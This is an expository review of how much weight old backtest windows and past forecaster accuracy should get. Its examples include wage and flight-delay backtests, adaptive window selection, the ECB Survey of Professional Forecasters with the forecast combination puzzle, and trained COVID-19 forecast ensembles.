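### A lasting change in what predicts pay

The earnings record comes from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, and covers 1975 to 2025. Five candidate models predict the logarithm of full-time workers' hourly wages, each from one characteristic: sex, education, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status. Baranovski treated the roughly 8,000 to 15,000 workers in each year's data as the whole population to calculate each candidate's true error. The backtest used only a random sample from each year. Each window used five years for training and the next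 year for scoring.

Sex was the best single predictor through 1982, and education has been the best since 1983. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, every weighting chose the wrong predictor for 1983, because no backtest window yet covered a year in which education was better. Using only the latest window picked up the change almost at once, while the half-life rule took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. The delay added little error. With equal weights, the excess error peaked at 0.012 in 1987, when the total error was about 0.28.

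The first window scored 1980, so only three windows came before the change in 1983. Equal weights caught up in 1990, when the windows that scored 1983 or later held 70% of the weight. The half-life rule caught up in 1988, when those windows held 75%. A year before each rule caught up, the share was 67% for equal weights and 69% for the half-life rule, which was not enough. The newer windows probably needed well over half the weight because education's lead was small at first, 0.005 in 1983 compared with 0.02 in 1990.

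Equal weights would have adapted much more slowly with a longer record. If the record had started 20 years earlier and sex had been the best predictor throughout, there would have been 23 old windows. New windows would then reach 70% of the weight after 54 windows under equal weights and after nine under the half-life rule. Education's growing lead would shorten both delays, but the earnings record is still a mild test of equal weights.

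The latest window became unreliable with smaller samples, and its excess error was three to four times that of the half-life rule at 100 or fewer workers a year. The table shows excess error, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over deployments from 1986 to 2025. The best candidate depends on the length of the training window, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Training years | Workers per year | Latest window only | $\rho=0.8$ | Five-year half-life | Equal weights |
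|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Baranovski fixed most of the design before comparing the weightings. The first deployment year was originally 1990, but Baranovski moved it to 1981 after finding that the best predictor had changed in 1983. A test starting in 1990 could not show how quickly each weighting adapted to that change. The record has only one such change, so the results depend heavily on its timing and size.

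### Brief changes in what predicts flight delays

The second record covers US domestic flights from January 2010 to December 2025. The candidates predict a flight's arrival delay from its departure hour, carrier, origin airport, destination airport or day of the week. Each window trains the candidates on five months of data and scores them on the next month.

Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 deployment months. Another candidate beat it in each of the other 49, but by a median of only 3.3 squared minutes, while total errors ranged from 355 to 1,452. These 49 months formed 21 spells, 18 of which lasted one or two months. The longest lasted 15 months and spanned the pandemic.

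With 2,000 flights a month, weighting all backtest windows equally always selected departure hour. Using only the latest window meant switching to whichever candidate had just led, and it did worse than equal weights in every calendar month from December to June. It did better only in September and October, when departure hour's summer lead ends. Equal weights had the lowest error of the three weightings at every sample size from 250 flights a month upward.

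The latest window's error was higher than that of equal weights by 5.6 squared minutes with 250 flights a month, 1.1 with 2,000 and 0.56 with 10,000. With no sampling noise in the scores, it was still 0.35 higher. Baranovski concludes that the latest window loses because the newest month points the wrong way. But 0.35 is only about a third of the gap at 2,000 flights and 6% at 250, so noise accounts for most of the gap in the smaller samples.

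With 100 or fewer flights a month, every weighting did far worse. Each window then had at most 500 training flights, too few to estimate average delays for 19 departure hours or 31 groups of airports. The day-of-week model needs only seven averages, and with 25 flights a month it was chosen about 97% of the time under equal weights. This is a mistake by Baranovski's measure, because it compares models fitted on all flights. An analyst with only 125 flights to train on might be better off with the day-of-week model.

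The half-life rule was never the worst of the three weightings in either record. It was nearly as good as the best $\rho$ on earnings, and on flight delays with at least 2,000 flights a month. But with 250 flights a month, its excess error was 2.4 times that of the best $\rho$.

### Letting the data decide how far back to look

The half-life rule fixes the rate of forgetting in advance. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the length of history from the data each time they compare two models. They use the difference between the two models' errors on the same observations, so fluctuations that affect both models largely cancel. The method has four steps:

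1. For each possible length of history, average the difference over that many of the latest periods.
2. Calculate a noise allowance for each average from the spread of the differences and the number of observations.
3. Compare each average with the average for every shorter history, and subtract both noise allowances from the gap. The largest result is the estimated drift, or zero if no result is positive.
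4. Choose the length with the smallest sum of noise allowance and estimated drift, and pick the model that its average favors.

Han and colleagues choose among many models by running a knockout tournament of such comparisons. In their experiments, the noise allowance for $n$ observations with standard deviation $v$ is about $2.45\,v/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a utility compares models A and B, and the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. In the table, a positive average means A's errors are larger.

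| Observations used | Average difference | Noise allowance | Estimated drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 25 | 0.60 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Latest 100 | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Latest 400 | −0.10 | 0.122 | 0.233 | 0.355 |

The averages for 25 and 100 observations differ by less than their combined noise allowances, so the method detects no drift between them. The averages for 100 and 400 differ by 0.60, which exceeds their allowances by 0.233. The method therefore uses 100 observations and picks B, whereas the utility would have picked A using all 400.

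Han and colleagues proved that the method's estimate is as accurate, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as the best length of history chosen in hindsight would guarantee. The full noise allowance also includes a term for the largest possible error, but they set it to zero in the experiments, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their results.

They tested the method on two real datasets. One task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, which drifts slowly. The other was to predict apartment prices in Dubai from month to month, where changes are more abrupt.

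| Periods used to compare models | Preprints: excess error × 1,000 | Apartments: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the method | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| Latest 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| Latest 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Latest 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The best fixed length was 64 weeks for the preprints and four months for the apartments. The method was not the best on either dataset, and always using 16 periods would have done as well as the method on both. The method's advantage is that the forecaster does not have to know that 16 is a good choice. The method had data from the same period in which the researchers measured the error, so these tests do not cover a change between the last observation and the forecast.

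### How much old data to train on

Old data also affect the models themselves, as in Pesaran and Timmermann's work on known breaks. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a way to choose a training window without knowing whether or how fast the data drift. The algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares every possible model's average error on the current window with its average error on the doubled one. It stops if the largest difference exceeds a threshold that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the number of observations in the current window.

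The algorithm never estimates the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that its error guarantee is within a constant factor of the guarantee a forecaster who knew the drift could get. The largest difference over all models can be hard to compute. Their results are also theoretical, so they do not show how well the algorithm works on real series. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar rule, choosing the longest recent window that shows no significant shift compared with every shorter one.

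Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, choose the training window and the type of model together, because flexible models need more data and so have to use older data. One of their examples has one observation per period and a straight line whose slope changes by $\eta$ each period, plus a small curve of size $\gamma$. If $\eta=0.0001$ and we ignore constants, the best training window is 100 periods for a linear model and about 250 for a flexible one. The error bound is $0.01+\gamma^2$ for the linear model and 0.025 for the flexible one, so the flexible model has the lower bound only if $\gamma^2$ is above 0.015.

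Capponi and colleagues' method, ATOMS, trains many combinations of model type, settings and window length, and uses a version of Han and colleagues' procedure to compare them in pairs. They tested it on the returns of 17 American industry portfolios. The table shows $R^2$, the share of squared returns that the forecasts explain. Always forecasting a return of zero would score zero. The last three columns cover recessions.

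| How the model is chosen | 1990–2016 | June–Oct. 1990 | May–Oct. 2001 | Nov. 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Scores from the latest 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Scores from the latest 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Scores from all past months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on the latest 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
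| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

ATOMS had the highest $R^2$ in every column, but its lead over the best alternative was large only in the 1990 recession, a test of five months. In the other two recessions, the lead was 0.002. Some of the inputs are monthly figures that the researchers assigned to every trading day of the month. If they did not lag these figures, a forecast made early in the month used later information. All the methods had the same inputs, so such a leak would affect the level of $R^2$ more than the ranking of the methods.

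In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) keep all the data from a fixed stretch of history and weight the training errors from each past period. They choose weights that minimize the expected mismatch between the next period and the weighted mix of past periods, plus a noise term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If drift dominates, the best weights can favor the latest period or decline exponentially with age, depending on how the drift behaves.

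They estimate the weights by finding the mix of earlier periods that best reproduces the averages of each later one. On the volatility of 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, this method clearly beat both pooling and using only the latest ten weeks. It was no better than ordinary exponential weights (p = 0.57), which its own weights closely resembled, so exponential weights may be enough for that kind of data.

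Baranovski's bound does not cover weights estimated from the same data. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) proves a guarantee that covers such weights, but only when they are applied to training data, not to backtest windows.

### When an old window is the relevant one

Giving older backtest windows less weight assumes that distributions move further apart over time. Recurring regimes break this assumption. Suppose a utility trains on September to January and wants to forecast February. The window from a year earlier has the same training months and the same scoring month. If conditions repeat exactly every year, that window's expected score is the error the utility wants to know, apart from the effect of limited training data.

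Under Baranovski's bound, this window counts for little. The bound compares last February with the recent autumn and winter, and the coming February with last year's autumn and winter, so $u_k$ and $r_k$ are both large. Baranovski concludes that an old window helps only if the latest training periods share its regime. This condition is too strict for a cycle that repeats exactly, because the error from training in one season and forecasting the next is then the same every year.

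To test seasonal weights on the flight record, Baranovski gave all the weight to windows that scored the same calendar month as the deployment month. Without sampling noise, the excess error was 1.20, against 1.22 for equal weights. The seasonal weights' error rose to 1.47 with 2,000 flights a month and to 3.84 with 250, because the method uses only one window in twelve, which makes the norm of the weights about 3.5 times as large. Delays are seasonal, but when a candidate other than departure hour was best in a given month, it was best again a year later only 12% of the time.

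Han and colleagues' method cannot skip periods, so to use data from last winter it must also include the summer in between. They leave seasonal patterns as an open problem. Mazzetto and Upfal show that old data can remain useful under one kind of recurring drift. In their example, conditions alternate every period between two slightly different versions, so consecutive periods differ by $\Delta$ but no past period differs from the present by more than $\Delta$. If $\Delta=0.001$, and ignoring constants, a method designed for accumulating drift would use about 100 observations and guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can use the whole record, and its error bound approaches 0.001 as the record grows. If the two versions were very different, the algorithm would stop adding older data early.

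Another approach is to select past data by relevance instead of age. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of stock forecasting, favors recent data but notes that age alone may not determine its relevance. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) warns that the past episode most similar to current conditions is not necessarily the most useful for forecasting. *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* (2026) trains a model on past outcomes to recognize useful episodes from information available when the forecast is made. This worked substantially better than a conventional similarity measure, but the model has to be trained separately for each dataset and forecast horizon.

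A forecaster could also choose $\rho$ by testing each value at earlier origins. Baranovski suggests this but has not tested it, and notes that the guarantee would weaken slightly with each value tried. In hindsight, the best $\rho$ was near 0 for earnings with 2,000 workers a year, and near 1 for flights with 250 or more a month. The flight record contains 21 brief changes of best predictor, so a forecaster could learn from it that a recent lead rarely lasts. The earnings record contained no such change before 1983, so a forecaster that year could not have learned the right $\rho$ from it.

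## The European Central Bank's survey of forecasters: estimated weights against the simple average

A forecaster who combines several forecasts still has to decide how much past accuracy should count. Economists have often tested this on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the ECB has run since 1999. *Twenty years of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (de Vincent‑Humphreys, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) describes how the survey covers inflation, economic growth and unemployment at six horizons. According to *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022), the ECB polls more than one hundred forecasters every quarter. It publishes the simple average of their answers, which gives every forecaster equal weight regardless of past accuracy.

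### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger's 1969 formula gives the best trained weights for two forecasts. Suppose both forecasts are right on average, their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$. If the first forecast has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the combined error has variance

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

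Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, then $w^* = 0.33/0.45 = 0.733$. The table shows the error variance for three weights, first if the forecasters stay as accurate as before and then if they swap accuracy.

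| Weight on the first forecaster | Variance, no swap | Variance after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (past best only) | 1.000 | 1.210 |
| 0.733 (trained weight) | 0.968 | 1.066 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.9925 | 0.9925 |

The trained weight gains 0.0245 over equal weights if nothing changes and loses 0.0735 after a swap. The loss is three times the gain, so the trained weight does better on average only if the chance of a swap is less than one in four.

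This limit is the same for any two forecasters. The variance can also be written as

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, 0.45 here. After a swap, the best weight is $1-w^*$. Equal weights are as far from that as they were from $w^*$, but the trained weight is now twice as far away as equal weights are, which makes its excess variance four times as large. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knew $w^*$ exactly, so in practice the limit is stricter.

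### Testing the schemes on the survey

*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) compared the simple average with many other ways of combining the survey's answers, in a backtest that used the data available at the time. The table lists the main kinds.

| Scheme | How it combines the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest |
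| Principal components | Finds a few patterns that the forecasts share and predicts the outcome from them |
| Performance weights | Gives forecasters with smaller past errors more weight, ignoring correlations |
| Least squares | Estimates the Bates–Granger weights, correlations included |
| Bayesian shrinkage | Estimates weights but pulls them toward a fixed starting point |

For growth and unemployment, only a few weighting schemes beat the simple average. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but its strength depended on the period the researchers examined.

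Geoff Kenny, one of the team, described early results in the ECB's research bulletin in November 2010. The test covered the 19 quarters from early 2004 to the third quarter of 2008, leaving out those that the financial crisis affected most. For growth, the best weighting schemes improved little on the simple average, and relying on whoever had recently been most accurate made one-year-ahead forecasts clearly worse. The gains were larger for inflation, where the simple average was consistently too low in those years and forecasters who did well were more likely to keep doing well.

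These comparisons favored the complicated schemes because, for each kind, Kenny showed the version that had done best in the test. The team also checked whether the search for the best version could explain the gains. In the published study they used White's reality check, which estimates how large the best scheme's lead would typically be if no scheme were truly better than the benchmark. In *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (December 2010), Kenny, Genre and colleagues still judged the inflation gain significant after allowing for the search. In the 2013 version, whose test period included the crisis, the improvement was no longer clear, and the reality check gave no grounds for assuming that it would last.

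None of the schemes forecast the slump of 2008 and 2009. Performance weights gave much the same forecasts as the simple average. Least-squares weights and the recent best forecaster did slightly better in the second and third quarters of 2009, when the recession was already under way. Least-squares weights can be negative, so the combined forecast could fall below every individual forecast.

A later test, *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020), used growth forecasts from 23 members over 70 quarterly surveys, through the end of 2016. Its method sets most weights close to zero and keeps the others close to each other. The method's root mean squared error was 1.450, compared with 1.502 for the simple average and 1.542 for a method that first selects forecasters and then weights them. The improvement over the simple average was about 3.5%, and it stayed about the same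 when the researchers removed three outliers.

### Why the average is hard to beat

Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In theory, the best weights can never do worse than equal ones, yet estimated weights often do. One explanation is that the estimates are too noisy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the estimated weight $\hat w$ is correct on average and independent of the new forecasts, the combined error has variance

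$$V(w^*) + D\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat w).$$

In the two-forecaster example, with $T$ past quarters of independent errors, the second term is about $0.968/T$. With 16 quarters, the total is 1.029, worse than the 0.9925 for equal weights. The trained weight matches equal weights only after about 40 quarters, and only if neither forecaster's accuracy changes over those ten years.

Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis had reached this explanation in 2009 using simulations. They advised anyone who estimates weights to ignore the correlations and weight each forecaster by the inverse of the error variance. In the example, this gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.548. If the variances were known exactly, the combined variance would be 0.984, so ignoring the correlation gives up almost two thirds of the possible gain. But this weight can be estimated much more precisely, with a standard error about a fifth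 as large. With 16 quarters of data, the expected variance is 0.986, still slightly better than equal weights.

Correlations are hard to use because small errors in them change the weights a lot. If the correlation in the example were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the best weights would be 1.375 and −0.375. Claeskens and colleagues show that one weight is negative and the other is above 1 whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 0.91. With 16 quarters of data and a measured correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.93.

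The problem grows with the number of forecasters. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, calculate that estimating weights for $m$ forecasters from $T$ periods increases the error variance by a share $(m-1)/T$, even under ideal conditions. For 23 forecasters and 70 quarters, that is 31%. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) also attributes unreliable estimates of how forecasters' errors move together to the survey's short record. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) reports a condition number of 31,112 for its regression using the survey's growth forecasts, so tiny changes in the data could change the estimated weights enormously. The forecasts are so similar that many different sets of weights fit the past almost equally well.

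Members also skip surveys, and the same paper fills each gap with the average of the other forecasts for that quarter. A member who skips a difficult quarter is therefore scored on that average, which can make their track record look better or worse than it should.

Elliott and Liao argue that noise explains the puzzle only if the possible gain is also small. If the best weights were much better than equal ones, even poor estimates of them would help. In the American counterpart of the ECB's survey, they found that forecasters had similar accuracy and positively correlated errors. They then drew many sets of correlations at random, assuming equal accuracy and no negative correlations or weights. In the vast majority of draws, knowing the exact weights gave a gain of less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, the 6% loss from estimating the weights exceeded nearly all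 of the gains. With 200 observations, the loss still exceeded about 90% of them. But assuming equal accuracy rules out one of the two reasons for unequal weights, so the gains would be larger where some forecasters really are better.

They also formed 6,648 groups of three American forecasters who had answered the same questions in more than 40 quarters. On data not used for estimation, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups, even though each group had only two weights to estimate. Many groups share members, so the results are far from 6,648 independent tests.

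The third explanation is that the best weights change. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that members of the ECB's survey differ in accuracy, but that their ranking depends on how difficult the period is to forecast, with some doing relatively well in calm periods and others in turbulent ones. Weights trained in calm years would then favor the wrong forecasters in a crisis, much like the swap in the example. If the best weights vary, a regression on the whole record estimates their average, which may not suit any particular quarter. Shorter windows and rules that update weights after each outcome adapt sooner but give noisier estimates.

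Wrong weights also increase the error more in a crisis. They add $D(w-w^*)^2$ to the mean squared error, and $D$ grows with the square of the disagreement between forecasters. The standard deviation of the survey's one-year growth forecasts rose from below 0.2 percentage points in late 2007 to above 0.6 in the second quarter of 2009, so the same mistake in the weights added about nine times as much squared error. In calm years, the forecasts are so close together that the choice of weights hardly matters.

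Instability is also a reason to combine forecasts. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, identified types of structural break under which a combination beats the best individual model. They also found that the simple average of survey forecasts beat the best model-based forecasts for most economic variables and horizons.

### Shrinking toward equal weights

A forecaster can also choose something between trained and equal weights. Shrinkage moves each of the $m$ estimated weights $\hat w_i$ part of the way toward $1/m$:

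$$w_i = (1-\kappa)\,\hat w_i + \frac{\kappa}{m}.$$

Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the trained weights, and $\kappa=1$ gives the simple average. In the two-forecaster example with 16 quarters of data and no swap, the best value of $\kappa$ is about 0.71, which gives the first forecaster an average weight of 0.567. The expected variance is then 0.985, compared with 1.029 for the trained weights and 0.9925 for equal weights. Even the best $\kappa$ improves on the simple average by only 0.7%, and in practice whoever combines the forecasts has to estimate $\kappa$ too.

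When a swap is possible, shrinking the trained weights toward equal weights reduces the expected variance, even if the forecaster knows the past accuracies exactly. If the probability of a swap is $p$, the best $\kappa$ is $2p$. At $p=0.25$, trained and equal weights have the same expected variance, 0.9925, but the weight halfway between them, 0.617, lowers it to 0.986.

Restricting the weights can have a similar effect. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) estimated weights for the ECB's survey with correlations included, but required every weight to be at least zero and all of them to add up to one. This excludes pairs such as 1.375 and −0.375, which are usually the product of noise. The restriction works even with more forecasters than quarters, and they report that it keeps the combined forecasts accurate on new data. It sets many weights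 to exactly zero. It also keeps the combined forecast within the range of the individual ones, which prevents the adjustment that helped least-squares weights in 2009.

Setting weights to zero can discard useful forecasters, as *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) shows in simulations with probability forecasts. In one setting, the simple average did well, and shrinking the trained weights toward equality improved the forecast steadily until the weights were equal. In the other, the trained weights beat the simple average. Some shrinkage improved them further by bringing back good forecasters whom the noisy estimates had excluded, but too much reduced their performance to that of the simple average. Averaging only a chosen subset of the forecasters worked well in both settings.

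Elliott and Liao reached a similar result mathematically. Under their assumptions, the simple average does worst when the best weights are equal within a group of forecasters and zero for everyone else. They therefore propose trying every subset of at least three forecasters and averaging the forecasts in the subset with the smallest past error. In their simulations with seven forecasters and 100 past observations, when only two forecasters should have received any weight, subset averaging had a mean squared error of 1.528, against 1.596 for estimated weights and 1.715 for the simple average. When six should have received weight, the simple average was better, at 1.183 against 1.232 for subset averaging. Searching for the best subset adds some error, so it helps only if many of the forecasters add nothing.

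Trained weights have done better with some other forecasts. Hubrich and Skudelny (2016) combined euro-area inflation forecasts from a range of models and tested the combinations before the financial crisis, after it, and over the whole period. Overall, performance-based weights beat the simple average. Models may differ from each other more consistently than professional forecasters do, since forecasters follow the same news and can read each other's published views.

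### Weights that also use the current forecasts

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink toward a different target. They start with weights $s_i$ calculated from past accuracy and then give less weight to forecasts that are far from the group's average $\bar y$ this time. In one version, the weights are the non-negative numbers adding up to one that minimize

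$$\sum_i w_i^2(\hat y_i-\bar y)^2+\lambda\sum_i (w_i-s_i)^2.$$

The first sum estimates the combined forecast's variance without using past data. If every forecast were equally far from the average, this sum would favor equal weights. The second sum keeps the weights close to the track record, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 2.0%, 2.2% and 3.0%, and their track records give them weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With $\lambda=0.2$, the new weights are 0.29, 0.43 and 0.28. The combined forecast is 2.36%, compared with 2.55% using the track-record weights alone and 2.40% using the simple average.

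Su and colleagues tested the method on the American survey from 2000 to the second quarter of 2025, which includes the pandemic and the inflation surge. For each quarter, they chose $\lambda$ using the previous 16 quarters and calculated the track-record weights from eight quarters at a time. The final forecast averages six versions of the method. The table shows root mean squared errors divided by those of a naïve forecast before 1996. The track-record weights in the table are those the method shrinks toward.

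| Variable | Quarter forecast | Simple average | Track-record weights | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Current | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.566 |
| GDP growth | Next | 1.597 | 1.584 | 1.541 |
| Change in unemployment | Current | 0.814 | 0.963 | 0.751 |
| Change in unemployment | Next | 2.713 | 2.578 | 2.574 |
| Consumer price inflation | Current | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| Consumer price inflation | Next | 1.197 | 1.205 | 1.194 |

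Averaged over both horizons, the new method's error was lower than the simple average's by 4.08% for growth, 5.73% for unemployment and 2.53% for inflation. The gain for growth was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.078). Su and colleagues also tried two other schemes that use only past accuracy, and in eight of the nine comparisons such schemes did worse than the simple average. They suggest this is because the survey's members keep changing.

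The inflation gain came almost entirely from forecasts of the current quarter, for which some data is already known. The gain for the next quarter was about 0.3%. The unemployment results probably depend heavily on the pandemic, because the American rate jumped by about nine percentage points in the second quarter of 2020, and squaring the errors gives that quarter a very large share of the total. The ECB tests also covered forecasts one and two years ahead, for which the combination schemes may rank differently.

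A second test used forecasts of Walmart's daily sales from M5, a 2020 forecasting competition. When the methods combined forecasts from the 15 top-ranked teams, the new method's error was 4.53% lower than the simple average's, and track-record weights alone lowered the error by 2.27%. The researchers scored the methods on the last seven of the competition's 28 days, but they picked the teams from the official ranking, which was based on all 28 days, so the test period influenced which teams were included. Every method combined the same teams, so this leak probably affected the size of the errors more than the differences between methods.

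Giving less weight to outlying forecasts protects the ensemble from typing errors and misjudgments, but it can do harm when the economy changes, because the first forecaster to notice the change will be far from the average and will lose weight. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier may have valuable private information, and they rely on track records to protect such forecasters. That helps only if the forecaster who notices the change was also accurate before it.

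## US epidemic forecasts: ensemble weights trained on past scores

Epidemic forecasters build track records faster than members of the ECB's survey, who forecast a few numbers each quarter. Epidemic forecasts can be checked against new outcomes every week, for dozens of places. In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a consortium of research groups, began collecting weekly forecasts from teams in universities, companies and government. It combined them into an ensemble, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used for its official forecasts.

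The teams forecast weekly deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead, and from July 2020 they also forecast weekly reported cases. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, examined whether weights trained on the teams' past scores improved the ensemble. They fixed their methods before the last ten months of the study, so those months serve as a check on the earlier backtest.

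### The score and the weights

Each team submits a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. Forecasts of cases have seven quantiles and forecasts of deaths have 23. If $q_k$ is the quantile for probability $\tau_k$ and $y$ is the outcome, the weighted interval score is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y \le q_k]-\tau_k\big)(q_k-y),$$

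where $\mathbf{1}[y \le q_k]$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the unit is cases or deaths. For a forecast that consists only of a median, the score is the absolute error. The table shows the score for two forecasts with three quantiles each.

| Quantiles for 25%, 50% and 75% | Score if the outcome is 100 | Score if the outcome is 150 |
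|---|---|---|
| 95, 100, 105 | 1.7 | 48.3 |
| 80, 100, 130 | 8.3 | 38.3 |

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one if it is right and worse if it is wrong, so a team gains nothing on average by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

Scores rise with the size of the epidemic, and teams sometimes skip weeks or states. The Hub therefore compares every pair of teams on the forecasts both made, and averages each team's score ratios into a relative score. A simple baseline, which repeats last week's count with a range that widens for weeks further ahead, has a relative score of 1. If no team skips a forecast, a team's relative score is its average WIS divided by the baseline's.

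Each week, the trained ensemble takes the ten members with the best relative scores over the last 12 weeks. A member with relative score $r_m$ gets the weight

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}.$$

If $\theta=0$, all members have equal weights, and a larger $\theta$ shifts weight to the best ones. For example, three members with relative scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 get weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 if $\theta=2$, and 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 if $\theta=10$. The Hub chooses the $\theta$ that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the 12 weeks, across all states. Apart from the scores, $\theta$ is the only number to estimate, so the estimation error that made weights for the ECB's survey unreliable should be much smaller here.

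A few weeks can still dominate the 12-week record. Suppose a member's WIS is 110 against the baseline's 100 in each of ten calm weeks, and 400 against 1,000 in each of two surge weeks. Its relative score is 1,900/3,000, or 0.63, although it did worse than the baseline in ten of the twelve weeks.

### Mean or median

The ensemble combines the members' forecasts separately for each quantile, using either a weighted mean or a weighted median. The weighted median is the smallest forecast for which the members at or below it hold at least half the weight. If five members with equal weights forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,092 and the median is 120.

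Forecasts as extreme as the last one do occur. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of older deaths, and about a third of that week's forecasts for the state predicted far more deaths than it had ever reported. In a progress report that year, Ray and colleagues showed that these forecasts hardly affected the median ensemble but led a trained mean to an unreasonable forecast, even though they had little weight in it. A 2% weight on a forecast of 10,000 deaths, for example, adds 200 deaths to the mean.

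The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. The equally weighted mean and median had similar scores in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. In *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022), the median of the Hub's forecasts was about 7% better than the mean for weekly deaths and 43% better for cumulative deaths.

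The median has a drawback when an epidemic starts to grow, because sometimes only one or two members forecast the growth correctly and the median does not reflect how far they are from the rest. The median ensemble's forecasts of cases tended to be too low. Screening out extreme forecasts beforehand would have the same drawback, because a correct early forecast of exponential growth looks like an outlier.

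Training can also remove the median's protection. If one member has more than half of the weight, the weighted median is essentially that member's forecast. This may be one reason Ray and colleagues found few consistent differences between the trained mean and the trained median.

### A backtest and a test fixed in advance

From July 2020 to April 2021, the team tried many versions of the trained ensemble, varying the length of the training window, the number of members, and whether the weights differed by horizon or quantile. Nearly all the evidence favored training, for both cases and deaths. On May 3, 2021, the team chose middle values for the later test, ten members and a 12-week training window, and kept them until March 14, 2022. They also applied the same methods to forecasts from a similar hub for 32 European countries. The table shows which kind of ensemble had the lower average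 WIS.

| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, development, July 2020 to April 2021 | Trained | Trained |
| US, fixed in advance, May 2021 to March 2022 | Trained | Untrained |
| Europe, fixed in advance, May 2021 to March 2022 | Untrained median | Untrained median |

On US cases, both trained ensembles did much worse than the equally weighted median. The trained mean's average WIS was about 2,000 higher, and the trained median's was about 2,400 higher. These average differences lay far outside the range of typical weekly differences, so a few extreme weeks probably account for most of the loss.

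The reversal came mainly from changes in the ensemble's member models and in the epidemic. Luck in choosing the settings probably played a small part, since the team did not pick the version with the best score. Leakage does not explain the reversal, because the team trained the weights only on figures available at each forecast origin.

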